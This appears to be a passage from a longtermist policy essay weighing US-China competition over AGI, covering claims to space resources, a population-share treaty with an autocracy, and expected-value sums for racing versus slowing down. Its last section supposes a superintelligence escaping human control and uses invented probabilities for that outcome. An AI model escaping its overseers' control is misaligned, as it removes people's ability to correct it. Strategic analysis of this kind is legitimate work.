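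Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a state with a temporary lead could use resources from space to outgrow all the others without any military action. The same could happen on a much larger scale beyond the solar system, where almost all usable resources are. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely.

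China's promises of non-interference would not prevent this, because they protect governments and an empty star system doesn't have one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China has joined, forbids countries to claim territory in space, but Forethought points out that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break it. A dominant state would also be hard to punish for breaking the treaty.

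All of this assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value, which many people would reject. Somebody who mainly wants today's nations to live well and freely could get almost everything they want on Earth, and would care far more about whether Beijing respected South Korea's elections than about who owned distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for giving a small share of resources to people whose views are easy to satisfy, because everybody else would give up so little. A hegemon that showed restraint on Earth could therefore give most people much of what they now want, while doing almost nothing for a longtermist who wants as many good lives as possible.

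### Dividing space with an autocracy

The United States and China could keep a single state from taking everything by agreeing on how to divide it. In 2026, Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI, faced the objection that such a deal could give an autocracy power forever. If China developed superintelligence alongside the United States and received a share of space proportional to its population, one dictator might have arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. That would be troubling even if most of them had lives worth living.

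The formula helps to test this objection. China has about 17% of the world's population. If it received 17% of all resources, and x were again 0.3, the total would be 0.17 × 0.3 + 0.83 = 0.881. If the two countries instead raced, with the winner taking everything, and China had a 17% chance of winning, the expected total would be the same. If China's chance were higher, the deal would be better than the race, even without counting the danger of a war.

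MacAskill also argues that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous fortune is better for most purposes than an 80% chance of all of it, because most governments could do nearly everything they wanted with much less. It would therefore be in the United States' interest to offer China a generous share, and China might accept to avoid the risk of losing everything.

But the averages don't show that the deal would guarantee a dictatorship, which a race might avoid. If the dictator were extremely cruel, with x at −5, the total under the deal would be 0.17 × (−5) + 0.83 = −0.02, so the suffering in 17% of space would cancel out everything good in the rest. A race with a 17% chance of a Chinese victory would have the same average, but an 83% chance that nobody suffered this way. An enforceable treaty would make matters worse for the dictator's subjects by stopping outsiders from rescuing them.

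A deal could reduce this danger by, for example, banning torture everywhere or giving everyone the right to leave. MacAskill thinks that countries could build AI systems to enforce treaties indefinitely, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey them. They could also agree to wait before settling other star systems, or make the first agreement temporary. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one after five years. An autocrat might refuse to let outsiders protect his subjects. The best time to insist on these protections would be before either side became dominant.

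### If nobody controls the AI

The scenarios so far assume that the winner controls its AI. Tomás B. accepted this assumption only for the sake of argument, and thought that treating AGI as a contest between nations was probably a mistake. In the same discussion, Mitchell Porter argued that a superintelligence, which neither the American founders nor Karl Marx planned for, would be so powerful that the differences between human political systems would be trivial by comparison. If it escaped human control, it would hardly matter which country had built it.

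Which country leads could still affect how likely this is. OscarD expects a Chinese lead to make it more likely, because fewer researchers in China work on keeping superintelligence under control and a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, leaving neither side time to be careful. A United States that was far ahead could slow down without losing its lead, though it might choose not to. On the other hand, a single state-run project in China would avoid a race between Chinese companies.

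In 2026 some people argued the opposite, that a Chinese win would not be much worse than an American one, because the Party is so determined to stay in power. A government that fears any rival centre of power has good reason to stop an AI it can't control. They point out that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and that Chinese courts have protected workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI. They also argue that the United States has already used AI for hacking and war, and that its great wealth has not reached everybody, so there is little reason to expect it to share the benefits of AGI.

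This case has several weaknesses:

- China may have refused the chips to help its own chipmakers, which would show a wish for independence and not caution about AI.
- Court rulings on dismissals may slow the use of AI in offices, but they do not stop anybody from training a more powerful model.
- A Chinese engineer who noticed a dangerous model would have to warn officials in private, and they might ignore the warning to avoid trouble, as Soviet officials did before the Chernobyl disaster.
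- China has been behind, and its behaviour as a follower may not show what it would do in the lead.

The argument also has little bearing on how either country would treat the rest of the world if its AI stayed under control. It gives a reason not to assume American AI would be safer, but it doesn't show that Chinese AI would be.

The danger of losing control matters most to the choice between racing and slowing down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing guarantees an American victory but carries a 50% chance of losing control of AI, which would make the future worth nothing. The expected value is 0.5. Now suppose that going slower cuts the chance of losing control to 20% but gives China a 30% chance of winning, with x at 0.3. The expected value is 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.63, so slowing down is better even though China might win. If going slower cut the chance of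 losing control only to 45%, the expected value would be about 0.43, and racing would be better.

The 30% chance may overstate the risk of slowing down. As Erich Grunewald observed in the replies to Tomás B., the choice is more likely to be whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve, and rarely whether AGI is developed in the United States or in China. Racing would then add a few months to the US lead, which would justify a serious risk of losing control only if those months decided who became dominant.
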